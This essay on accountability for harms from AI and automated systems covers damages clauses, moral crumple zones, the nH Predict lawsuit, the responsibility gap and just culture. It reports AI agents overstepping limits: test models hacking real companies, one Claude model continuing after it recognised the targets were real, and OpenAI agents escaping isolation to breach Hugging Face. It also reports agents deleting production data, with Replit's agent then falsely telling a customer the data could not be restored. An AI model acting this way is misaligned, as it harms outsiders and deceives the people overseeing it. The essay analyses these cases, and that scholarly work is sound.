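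A limit on damages can also remove the reason to make a product safer. Suppose the average miss costs $20,000 in damages, so that 80 misses cost $1.6 million a year. For $200,000, the vendor could correct the tool's tendency to miss hard cases, which would prevent 30 misses and save $600,000 in the first year. A vendor that had to pay all the damages would make the correction. But if the contract limits its share to its annual fee of $100,000, it pays $100,000 whether there are 80 misses or 50, and gains nothing from the correction. The hospital pays the rest, so it would be willing to pay the vendor $200,000 to make the correction. But it can only offer to do so if it knows about the tendency, and the vendor has little reason to look for it.

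A disclaimer can still be fair. A developer can't foresee everything customers will do with its product. If it clearly warns that it tested a tool only on adults, and a clinic uses the tool on newborns anyway, the clinic has taken on that risk. A contract may well make patients safer if it gives a risk to the party best able to control it, along with the information needed to do so. Whether a contract does this depends partly on bargaining power. Hopkins and colleagues note that large corporate customers can influence the firms upstream, while most users can see little of what happens there.

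A damages clause covers only part of what an injured person may need. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm: stopping it (recourse), correcting it (repair), compensating for it (reparation) and preventing it. A hospital that wants the vendor to correct the tool or give advance notice of updates has to negotiate those terms separately. Patients have no part in these negotiations. The contract can settle whether the vendor or the hospital ultimately pays, but it generally can't take away a patient's right to sue.

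Hopkins and colleagues argue that people chose how to set up every part of the AI supply chain and could choose differently, even though nobody designed the chain as a whole. They think the lack of an overall design has let powerful firms assume that they bear little responsibility. An executive who signs a contract with no provision for reporting errors therefore can't claim that the chain's complexity left her no choice.

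### Humans in the loop and moral crumple zones

Organisations can also shift risk by putting a "human in the loop", which means requiring a person to check or approve what a machine recommends. Suppose the hospital's protocol says that nurses must always use their own judgement, whether or not the tool raises a flag. Nurses can mostly do this on full rounds, when the hospital misses 30 patients. On reduced rounds it misses 80, and the main effect of the same protocol may be to determine who gets the blame for them.

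The EU's AI Act will require organisations that deploy high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A nurse who knows that a patient needs a second visit but is not allowed to depart from her schedule lacks that authority, even if she is well trained.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and blaming the person similarly protects the system and its makers. In a 2019 paper, Elish wrote that this can happen by accident or on purpose. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand at an altitude where they had little practice doing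 so.

The label is wrong if the human had control. One test is whether a competent, attentive person with the same time, information and authority would probably have prevented the harm. A nurse who had time to act on a flag but ignored it is at fault. The safety driver in Tempe was also at fault, at least in part, even if prosecutors should have charged others as well. The manager who cut the nursing rounds can't claim the label either, because he controlled the schedule.

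Some users have only partial control over the decisions they approve. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes a lawsuit over a system that allegedly let doctors at the American insurer Cigna deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If the allegation is true, the doctors had no time to review the files and so no real control over whether any particular denial was right, but they could have refused to sign. It would be fair to blame them for approving denials they hadn't checked, but not for errors in the system's recommendations.

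### The nH Predict litigation

Another lawsuit bears on how much control reviewers had over decisions about nursing-home care. In November 2023 the estate of Gene Lokken sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. UnitedHealth runs Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans through which some older Americans receive Medicare, their public health insurance. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023) reported that the class action could involve thousands of people in 21 states.

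Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter, a former insurance executive and now a critic of the industry, writes that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and stopped after an algorithm determined he was done. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

The algorithm, nH Predict, belongs to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary. It compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. The estimate can help a family plan, but it will be wrong for many patients because people with similar injuries recover at different speeds.

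According to Potter, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projected length, and staff who missed it risked discipline, whatever the patient's doctor thought. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average across patients, a reviewer could have given one patient extra days, but only if others left earlier than projected.

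UnitedHealth has publicly defended itself by saying that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. When the suit was filed, the company said the tool was a guide to what help a patient might need, and that coverage decisions followed Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

The target bears directly on this defence. If UnitedHealth enforced it as alleged, reviewers had formal authority to depart from the estimate but risked their jobs by using it. A family that blamed the reviewer for ending Lokken's care would then be blaming a moral crumple zone, and the people to question would be the executives who set the target. If the tool was only a guide that reviewers were free to ignore, the reviewers were in control. UnitedHealth could then reasonably deny that a machine decided, but it would have to defend the decisions as its own staff's judgement and couldn't use the estimate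 to excuse wrong ones.

It is hard to establish how many of the denials were wrong. The complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The 90% figure covers only appealed denials, so it isn't the algorithm's error rate, although many people have quoted it as that. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed. Nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980, so the share of wrong denials could be anything from about 0.2% to almost 100%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share is probably below 90%.

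Potter also cites federal investigators, who found that about 95% of appealed denials of skilled nursing care ended in approval. The rate was 97% where naviHealth had processed the request. Because these rates are so close, the problem may be more with how insurers generally refuse this kind of care than with one algorithm, although the 95% figure may include naviHealth's cases.

Few appeals also mean little feedback. On the complaint's figures, the insurer would have to reverse only 18 decisions in 10,000 and would save money on all the others, whether or not they were correct. It could change the process but had a financial reason not to, while the harm from mistakes fell on patients who were old, ill and unlikely to appeal. The separation between firms can't explain this, because one corporate group owned and used the tool. NaviHealth also served a rival insurer, Humana, which faces its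 own class action on nearly identical facts. Humana did not own the tool, but it still had to decide how much to rely on it.

Potter reports that the suit against UnitedHealth has survived a major challenge and that the company has had to hand over internal information. Neither development means the court has found the allegations true.

### The Irregular test incidents

Unlike in the nH Predict case, where one corporate group made most of the decisions, several companies shared the decisions in a series of incidents in 2026. AI developers hire a company called Irregular to test whether their models could carry out cyberattacks. Between July and September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that models in Irregular's tests had entered the systems of real companies outside the tests.

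Irregular, which built the test environments, reports in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers invented a name for a fictional target company without noticing that it matched a real internet domain. Internet access was also switched on unintentionally, so some models targeted the real company, mistaking it for part of the exercise. In a similar test described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the developer's instructions wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. OpenAI reports that its models received the same false information.

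Muse Spark 1.1, a model supplied by Meta, entered the systems of an outside company that Meta did not name. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, quote Meta's spokesman, who attributed the internet access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and said that Meta learned of the incident from Irregular. Cyprus Mail's *Meta AI model hacks company during cybersecurity test* (2026) cites a report that the model altered the company's internal environment.

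Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's security team contacted the companies, and that Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. Google's account may differ slightly, because Google said it had detected the incidents itself that month (The Brussels Times, *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*). Google also said the incidents did no damage (Xinhua, *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test*, 2026).

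Meta blames the contractor. Anthropic attributed its own incidents to a misunderstanding between it and Irregular, and a source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards. Internet access isn't always a mistake in such tests, as Irregular says some need it to be realistic. If the two sides never settled whether a given test should have access, a developer that blames a misconfiguration by its contractor leaves out its own part in the misunderstanding.

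The developers could also have checked. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could both have tested the connections beforehand and monitored the runs more closely. The incidents were rare, occurring in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, and Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests. But when Anthropic went through its records on 23 July, it identified all three of its incidents by the next day, in six of 141,006 runs. The incidents, the earliest from April, had gone unnoticed for up to three months because nobody had looked, and a developer with Anthropic's resources could have looked sooner.

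Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, sees the episode as a failure to manage a supplier, not as four developers losing control of four models. This view is right about the open connection, but what each model did with it also depended on its developer. Google says that Gemini stopped when it recognised that the companies were real. An older Claude model also recognised this but carried on. Anthropic had also removed the usual safeguards against misuse to measure what its models could do, and it says they would have blocked the behaviour. Removing them was reasonable only if the environment was sealed, so Anthropic had a particular reason to make sure it was.

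Irregular maintains that the developers' disclosures all concern the same underlying issue and are "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record that a shared root cause does not turn several incidents into one. Both ways of counting are useful for accountability, because Irregular may have to answer for one faulty test design, while each company whose systems a model entered has its own complaint and its own claim to be told what happened.

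The outside companies had agreed to none of this and depended on those responsible to tell them. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. The public learned in stages, over seven weeks. On 7 August Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*), although it later said that it had already notified every relevant developer by then. It said it had waited to publish its report until its customers had commented publicly, out of respect for their processes. Google confirmed its incidents only on 18 September, after a newspaper had reported them. According to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*, Google thought public disclosure was unnecessary because the model's safety mechanisms had ultimately stopped it. That may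 reflect well on the model, but it also meant that the company under scrutiny decided whether outsiders could ask about the test.

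## Why responsibility is hard to locate when many people contribute

Blaming someone for one of the hospital's missed patients normally requires showing that the person helped cause the miss, could have acted otherwise, knew or should have known about the danger, and did something wrong. When many people contribute to a harm, each may be able to deny at least one of these claims.

### How everyone can have an excuse

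Sometimes no single person's contribution seems to have made a difference. *Being implicated* gives the example of a man pinned to the floor by a beam after an earthquake brings down his house. Three passers-by, unaware of each other, hear him calling but walk on because the weather is bad and the site looks dirty. Moving the beam would have taken two people, so each passer-by can point out that the man would have died even if she had stopped.

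Officials make a similar excuse when they say that somebody else would have done the same in their place. Dennis Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, replies that if this excused one person, it would excuse all the others too, and nobody would be responsible. Each passer-by's refusal also counts as a cause under Porter and colleagues' test, because any two refusals were enough to doom the man and each refusal was a necessary part of such a pair.

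People may also deny that they had control. Thompson thinks officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean they did not choose their options. He cites Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. A hospital manager whose budget shrinks may have to cut something, but she can still decide what to cut and whether to count the missed patients afterwards. She should answer for those decisions, but not for the size of the budget.

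Knowledge is the condition for responsibility most likely to fail for everyone at once. Someone who knew both that the sepsis tool tends to miss hard cases and that the hospital had cut its nursing rounds could have predicted the extra misses, but perhaps nobody knew both. Under Thompson's standard, that would not excuse the hospital's managers. An executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake she did not foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Even if the managers did not know that the tool tends to miss hard cases, they should have known that nurses who see patients less often will overlook more of them.

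Finally, everyone may have met the standards of their own job, or fallen only slightly short. Thompson believes that this leaves some responsibility unaccounted for, because after a forum has blamed everyone who erred, the damage from an oil spill or a financial crisis still far exceeds the sum of their errors. But one person acting alone can also do terrible damage through a small fault, as when a driver glances at her phone and kills a child. Few people would conclude that part of the responsibility for that death is missing.

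### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, and in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He rejected the usual answers, which assign responsibility by rank or place it on the organisation as a whole, and proposed judging each official's own contribution and excuses. In a later essay, he explains that blaming only the organisation is a mistake because it either treats all its members as equally guilty or lets all of them off. He does not object to fining the organisation as well.

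*The Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011) describes the problem as a gap in the distribution of responsibility. A later book by van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, defines it more precisely as a situation in which it is reasonable to hold a group morally responsible for an outcome, but not reasonable to hold any member responsible for it.

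By this definition, the passers-by are not a case of many hands, since each did wrong by ignoring the man. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that a random collection of people like this has no responsibility beyond that of its members, because they have no relationship that makes them a group. The definition suits organisations better, but only if an organisation can be responsible when none of its members is, which philosophers of group agency dispute.

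People also use "many hands" to describe cases where several members of a group are each responsible for something. Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, where nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. If the vendor's forecast was careless and the managers ignored their own figures, responsibility for the hospital's misses is fragmented. A patient's family can then complain to those responsible, though they may have to complain to the vendor and the managers separately.

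At the other extreme, *Who Is Responsible* argues that everyone who knowingly joins in a collective wrong is fully responsible for it, even if a million people kill someone by each dropping a grain of sand. Otherwise, it argues, nobody would have to account for the crime. This is persuasive for a crowd that stones someone to death, but it depends on the participants knowing what they are doing together. The vendor, managers and nurses did not know, so the argument doesn't make each of them responsible for all 70 unexpected misses.

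### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability. She described four barriers to it: many hands, "bugs", using the computer as a scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies all four to machine learning.

Many people contribute to a learned model. Some define the task and choose the data, others train and compare many versions, and others monitor the chosen version in use. Developers may also start from a large company's general-purpose model, which is itself the work of many people. A bias can enter with the data and grow when developers choose between versions. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless think that tracing such a harm is a technical challenge that people can address, and they suggest auditing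 each stage separately instead of only the finished system.

Nissenbaum complained that programmers called their errors "bugs", as if they were natural hazards for which nobody had to answer. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because even a good statistical model makes some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If 10,000 people use it, about 600 get a wrong result, and the developers can say that they expected this. If accuracy falls to 90% in practice, another 400 people get a wrong result. The developers may call these extra errors a bug, even if the cause is that they tested the system on the wrong kind of patients.

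Developers can also make the system a scapegoat by saying that it performed exactly as specified, as if nobody had chosen to accept a 6% error rate. Cooper and colleagues note that a developer can switch between the two excuses, calling an error a bug when someone rejects the specification as a defence, and citing the specification when someone rejects the bug as one. A developer may also blame a missed tumour on chance, because training the same model on the same data in a different order can change how well it detects tumours. But developers decide how many versions to train and which one to release. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet helps cause the death but has no intentions.

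Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, agree that an AI system cannot be responsible, but they think people's complaints about it are useful evidence. People who complain they don't understand a system may be pointing to a failure to explain it. If staff say they couldn't change its decision, their employer may have taken away their authority. When people call a system unethical, its design or deployment may have violated a shared norm. The idea is sensible, but Killoran and Park don't test whether sorting complaints this way leads investigators to the right people.

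Ownership without liability can block accountability even when everyone knows who caused the harm. Companies claim strong property rights over their software but use their terms of service to disclaim liability for what it does. They may also cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out.

None of these barriers is permanent. With better debugging tools, an error once considered inevitable can count as negligence. Cooper and colleagues point out that computer scientists could have dismissed algorithmic discrimination as unavoidable, but many of them developed training methods to reduce it. Regulators can also help. After the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the American regulator restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*.

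### Not knowing who is responsible, and there being no one

When an inquiry identifies nobody as responsible, it may have failed to find the responsible person, or there may be no such person. The two situations need different remedies.

Suppose one of five hospital managers, tired of complaints about false alarms, raised the score at which the sepsis tool flags a patient, and nobody recorded who did it. One manager is to blame, but an inspector can't tell which without better evidence. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) recommends permanent logs that a system creates as it acts, because explanations produced afterwards can be false. In 2025, for example, a coding agent from Replit wiped a customer's database and then told him it couldn't be restored, though it could. Where evidence is too expensive to gather, van Hees, in *Moral Responsibility and Mechanism Design*,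 proposes procedures designed to reveal who was responsible. If the hospital should have kept a log, whoever was in charge of its records can also be held responsible for the inspector's inability to identify the manager.

Suppose two doctors prescribe different drugs to the same patient. Both drugs have passed their trials, and both doctors check for known interactions and find none. The patient dies from an interaction that nobody had discovered. Many people contributed to this death, but an investigation will find nobody at fault. The family needs compensation that doesn't depend on fault, and someone should have the job of watching for such interactions in future.

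Thompson proposes a forward-looking remedy of this kind, in which organisations appoint particular people to look for defects in how the organisation works and to correct them or recommend changes. If these overseers neglect the task and a disaster follows, investigators will know whom to blame, even if many others contributed. Thompson admits that the overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because people often learn most about an organisation from friends who work there.

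Investigators can also decide not to name anyone responsible. The 9/11 Commission said that it did not aim to assign individual blame. Thompson reports that one of its chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. The commission's decision not to name individuals is therefore not evidence that no individual was at fault.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible, however few people are involved. His argument has five premises:

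1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose differently.
2. An ordinary machine behaves as its manual describes, so the operator controls it and is responsible. If it departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A machine that learns during use changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular case.
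4. People often can't supervise the machine either, because it is too fast, has information they lack, or replaces an expert who isn't available.
5. Giving up such machines is not an acceptable option, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be blamed for some of what learning machines do, and that society can't avoid such cases. In one of his examples, a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually become as short as possible, but the lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. A short average wait doesn't establish who is responsible for the executive's delay.

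The sepsis tool fits the third premise less well if it stops learning before the vendor sells it, because the vendor can then test the version nurses will use. Even with the lift, someone can have some control without being able to predict a particular error. A man who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even though he couldn't predict which child it would bite.

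According to this objection, whoever knowingly chose to use an unpredictable machine is responsible. Matthias anticipates the objection in his footnotes. He grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without a proper warning, but calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. The fifth premise matters because if people could do without the machine, they would be responsible for choosing it.

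But the fifth premise is too general to excuse a particular decision. Even if society needs automated diagnosis, no company has to give a particular machine more power than the machine needs. According to Medsker and Virmani, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was working on a defect in a service that tracks cloud costs in December 2025 when it deleted and rebuilt the production environment. This caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon blamed user error, because an engineer's permissions had been too broad.

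Medsker and Virmani reply that no human could have stopped the agent in time, and they describe such failures as "everyone's and no one's". But their own account identifies human decisions that someone can answer for. The agent had permission to delete the environment, and Amazon had not extended to agents its rule that two people must approve such changes. By Thompson's standard, the people who made these decisions can be held responsible if they should have known that an agent with such permissions might delete something important, even if they did not predict this particular deletion.

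Matthias's argument works better where the decision to use the machine was right. Suppose a remote clinic without a pathologist uses a tool that detects lung cancer, another of his examples, and warns patients about false alarms. A patient who gets a false alarm may suffer badly without anyone being to blame, but so may a patient who has a known side effect from a well-tested drug. Matthias himself says that society shares the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. Learning machines may make such accidents more common, but this is a weaker claim than saying they create a new kind of responsibility gap. Killoran and Park add that in aviation and pharmaceuticals, investigators can rarely trace everything that happened, yet people still answer for their decisions about design and use.

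Another objection is that responsibility has several forms, and one can be absent while others remain. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility as one. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the book by van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart distinguishes five senses of responsibility. Accountability, blameworthiness and liability concern past events. Obligation is a duty to bring something about in the future, and virtue is a readiness to take on such duties with good judgement. A company that couldn't control one output may have a good defence against blame, but it still has a duty to explain what happened and to prevent it from happening again.

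In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard the case of Jake Moffatt, whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and awarded Moffatt C$812, even though nobody at the airline had chosen the chatbot's words. Medsker and Virmani caution that the case was unusually simple, with one identifiable victim, one clear cause and a competent forum. A payment also can't satisfy a victim who wants somebody to admit fault.

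Some responsibility gaps exist only because an organisation arranged its work badly, and it can prevent these. Medsker and Virmani hold that human oversight is real only if operators know why a system proposes an action, which data it used and whether anyone can reverse the action. Operators also need time to think and the power to refuse. Managers who deploy a system without these safeguards can be held responsible for that decision. Where a machine acts too quickly for anyone to approve each step, a problem Matthias could raise, the company can restrict it in advance. Replit's agent had instructions not to touch the customer's live data but was still technically able to delete them.

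### From "the risk is systemic" to "no one is accountable"

After an accident, a company may argue that no one is accountable because the risk was systemic. To get from how the harm arose to who has to answer for it, the company needs the further premise that nobody who contributed could reasonably have foreseen this kind of harm and done something to reduce it. The company usually holds the relevant records, so it is fair to expect it to defend that premise.

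Even with this premise, the argument shows only that no one is to blame. The company may still be accountable in Bovens's sense, which does not depend on fault.

The missing premise is plausible for people who burned coal in the early nineteenth century. A woman who heated her house with coal in 1820 contributed to climate change, but she could not have known this, and her own fire made almost no difference. The premise became less plausible as scientists learned about warming, and it became false for governments and energy companies long before it did for most households. Similarly, the first company to suffer a previously unknown interaction between two AI systems may have a good excuse, but its competitors lose that excuse once they can read about the incident.

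In the 2018 Uber self-driving crash in Tempe, the risk came from the system as a whole. But Uber's managers could have foreseen that drivers would stop watching the road, and they already had cameras in the cars to check.

At 80 misses a year, about 20 of the hospital's patients go unnoticed in the first three months, compared with the two or three that the vendor forecast. The managers may have a good excuse for the earliest misses, but after three months they could have discovered the problem by counting the missed patients.

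## Whether blame helps or harms safety

The nurses could tell the hospital's managers about the missed patients, but may stay silent if they expect to be punished. Many safety engineers therefore think investigators should stop looking for someone to blame.

### Leveson's argument against blame

Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that "blame is the enemy of safety." People who fear punishment hide their mistakes, and the organisation loses feedback it needs to control its processes. Blame also tends to end an inquiry once a culprit is found, so the next person faces the same conditions that led to the mistake.

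Suppose the hospital's nurses report half of their misses when they feel safe doing so. Managers would receive about ten reports in the first three months, as many misses as the vendor forecast for the whole year, and would have good reason to look at the nursing schedule. If fear reduced reporting to one miss in 20, they would receive about four reports a year and might conclude that the tool was doing better than promised. Fear might also make nurses more careful, but even if it prevented 5 of the 80 misses, the hospital would be worse off, because managers who knew about the problem could prevent 50 by restoring the rounds.

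This calculation assumes that managers depend on the nurses for the information. If managers already counted missed patients from medical records, they would lose little if the nurses stayed silent.

A real case shows why a nurse might keep quiet about an error. In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, gave Charlene Murphey a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and Murphey died. Vaught admitted the error straight away. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide, and she received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, because she had overlooked several warnings, including one on the vial. But prosecutors did not charge the hospital, which had failed to report the error to regulators.

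### Just culture

Few safety researchers want to abolish blame. Many hospitals and airlines aim for a "just culture", which protects people who make honest mistakes and disciplines those who are reckless. In a widely used version by the engineer and lawyer David Marx, managers console someone who slips, coach someone who has drifted into a risky habit, and punish someone who knowingly takes an unjustifiable risk. The psychologist James Reason recommended a substitution test, which involves considering whether an equally qualified colleague might have done the same in that situation.

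Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has flown airliners, thinks such schemes skip the most important question, which is who has the authority to draw the line between an honest mistake and recklessness. In *Just Culture* (2007), he argues that this line doesn't exist until somebody draws it, usually in hindsight. He also asks what part people who know the work should play in drawing it, and how well the law protects safety reports from prosecutors.

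At the hospital, the managers who had cut a nurse's rounds might also decide whether she was reckless, and they would have an interest in finding that she was. A panel of nurses would understand the work better, but patients' families might suspect it of protecting a colleague. Dekker's questions expose this conflict of interest but don't settle who should judge.

In later work, Dekker favours a restorative approach. A manager using it asks who was hurt, what they need and whose job it is to provide it, before asking which rule somebody broke. The nurse still has to account for what she did, and she may have to face the family and help prevent another miss.

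### Evidence from aviation and hospitals

Confidential reporting in American aviation grew out of a crash. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided crashing after the same misunderstanding about when to descend, but the warning had not reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could also punish them, so the space agency NASA took over running it in 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

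Pilots, controllers and others have sent NASA more than two million reports, but that number alone doesn't show how many they would have sent without the protection, or how many accidents the reports prevented. Denmark offers a better comparison. In 2001 it changed its law so that aviation staff could report incidents confidentially and without punishment. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Such a large jump is unlikely to be chance, but the law also made it an offence not to report, which may explain part of the increase.

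In hospitals, the number of reports is harder to interpret. In a 1996 study of eight nursing units in two hospitals, Amy Edmondson found higher rates of detected drug errors in units with more supportive managers. She concluded that staff in these units were probably more willing to discuss their errors, and did not necessarily make more of them. A rise in reports after a hospital adopts a just culture could therefore mean that staff are reporting more of their errors, or that care has become worse.

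Surveys suggest that just-culture programmes have changed American hospitals only a little. A federal survey asks hospital staff questions such as whether they feel their mistakes are held against them. In 2018 an average of 47% of answers to these questions across 630 hospitals were favourable, the lowest score of the survey's 12 areas. The figure was about 44% a decade earlier, but different hospitals took part each time, so the comparison is rough. Marc Edwards, who studied the adoption of just culture in American hospitals, concluded in 2018 that it had not reduced the reluctance to report or the culture of blame.

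Results were more encouraging at Mersey Care, an English health trust that adopted Dekker's restorative approach in 2016. Kaur and colleagues (2019) found fewer suspensions and dismissals and more reports of adverse events, and estimated that the trust saved about £2.5 million, or 1% of its costs. But the study covered one trust before and after the change, without a comparison group, and Dekker co-wrote it.

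Avoiding blame doesn't guarantee a deeper inquiry either. Kellogg and colleagues (2017) reviewed 302 investigations at an American academic hospital that used root cause analysis, a method meant to look beyond individual error. Training was still the most common remedy, at about 20% of the proposed solutions, so investigators who avoid blaming a nurse can still focus on correcting what she does.

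There is fairly good evidence that protection can increase reporting, at least in aviation, but only weak evidence on whether fewer people get hurt as a result.

### The case for blame

People who have been harmed often want more than a safer system. Vincent, Young and Phillips (1994) asked 227 patients and relatives in England why they were taking legal action over medical injuries. Some wanted compensation, but they also wanted to know what had happened, to prevent it from happening to others, and to make the staff or the hospital account for their actions. Dekker's restorative approach can meet several of these needs, and a sincere apology may be enough after an honest mistake. But this approach is inadequate for a family whose mother died because a manager saw figures showing the danger and ignored them. Investigators who refuse to say that the family was wronged withhold part of the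 truth from them.

Sanctions can also make people more careful. The physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, both leaders of the patient-safety movement, argued in 2009 that hospitals had taken "no blame" too far. Many hospitals had hand-washing rates between 30% and 70%, long after everyone knew that hand-washing prevents infections. They thought that once a hospital provides training and convenient dispensers, a doctor who still won't wash his hands is at fault, and they proposed penalties such as a short suspension.

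The evidence that pressure works on firms is stronger. California's workplace-safety regulator chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection at random, so Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) could compare them with similar firms it had not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms, and their cost fell by 26%. Matthew Johnson (2020) studied the effect of the federal regulator's press releases about firms' safety violations. The regulator issued them only for penalties above a certain size, so he could compare cases just above and just below the cut-off. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at nearby workplaces in the same industry. Other employers had evidently seen the publicity and wanted to avoid similar publicity themselves.

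Saying "the system failed" can also protect the people who designed the system. Leveson doesn't intend this, but an inquiry that finds no one at fault clears both an overworked nurse and the manager who overworked her, and the manager usually benefits more.

### Whether a firm should get a nurse's protection

Reporting programmes offer protection in exchange for information. This exchange makes sense for a nurse who almost gives the wrong drug but notices in time, because nobody else may ever find out unless she reports it. She also gained nothing from the mistake, and the threat of punishment can do little to prevent a slip she didn't intend.

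A firm is usually in a different position from a nurse. It keeps records that a court or regulator can demand, and it may have made money by taking the risk. It can also afford lawyers and survive a fine, whereas a nurse may lose her career. In Johnson's study, publicly blaming one firm appears to have made others safer, and nobody has found a comparable effect from publicly blaming nurses.

But a firm that fears blame can also hide information, by no longer measuring a risk or by letting its lawyers control the investigation. Records rarely explain why an employee thought a dangerous test was safe to continue, so investigators may have to ask her. It therefore makes sense to protect what individual employees tell investigators while leaving the firm open to sanctions. This is harder with a small clinic or a two-person software company, where punishing the firm is almost the same as punishing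 the people in it.

### Separating investigation from liability

The United States tries to get both honest answers and sanctions by having different bodies investigate and punish. The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, looks for causes and recommends changes, while courts and prosecutors decide who must pay or go to prison. The NTSB can subpoena records and witnesses. It lets airlines and manufacturers supply experts to help, but excludes lawyers and insurers from this role.

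This separation is incomplete. The law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of civil suits for damages, but litigants may use its investigators' factual findings, and a witness who speaks to the NTSB may still face prosecution. RAND warned in a 2000 study of the NTSB that companies that help with an investigation have an interest in its result. The NTSB can't force anyone to adopt its recommendations. Victims must rely on a court or prosecutor for a judgement of fault, and they may never get one if nobody sues or if prosecutors charge only the person nearest to the accident.

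### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No equivalent of the NTSB investigates AI incidents, and several very different inquiries followed.

| Inquiry | What it asked | What it could compel | What it published | What changed |
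|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | How the agents escaped and why its safeguards failed | Its own records and staff | A technical report and a summary | Monitoring, isolation and rules for stopping tests |
| **METR and Redwood Research** | How the agents behaved, reasoned and cooperated | Nothing | A report on the same day as OpenAI's | The public account of the agents' motives |
| **Senate subcommittee** | Why OpenAI continued testing, and what other incidents it had had | Nothing by letter, though Senate committees can issue subpoenas | Its questions and a public hearing | No agreed next step |
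| **Federal Trade Commission (FTC)** | Whether AI companies had broken consumer-protection law | Documents and testimony | No findings so far | Nothing publicly known so far |

OpenAI disclosed that it had missed several warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May one of the company's teams saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced a security alert to one of the tests on 27 June, and the on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop the test. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing, but the leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance.

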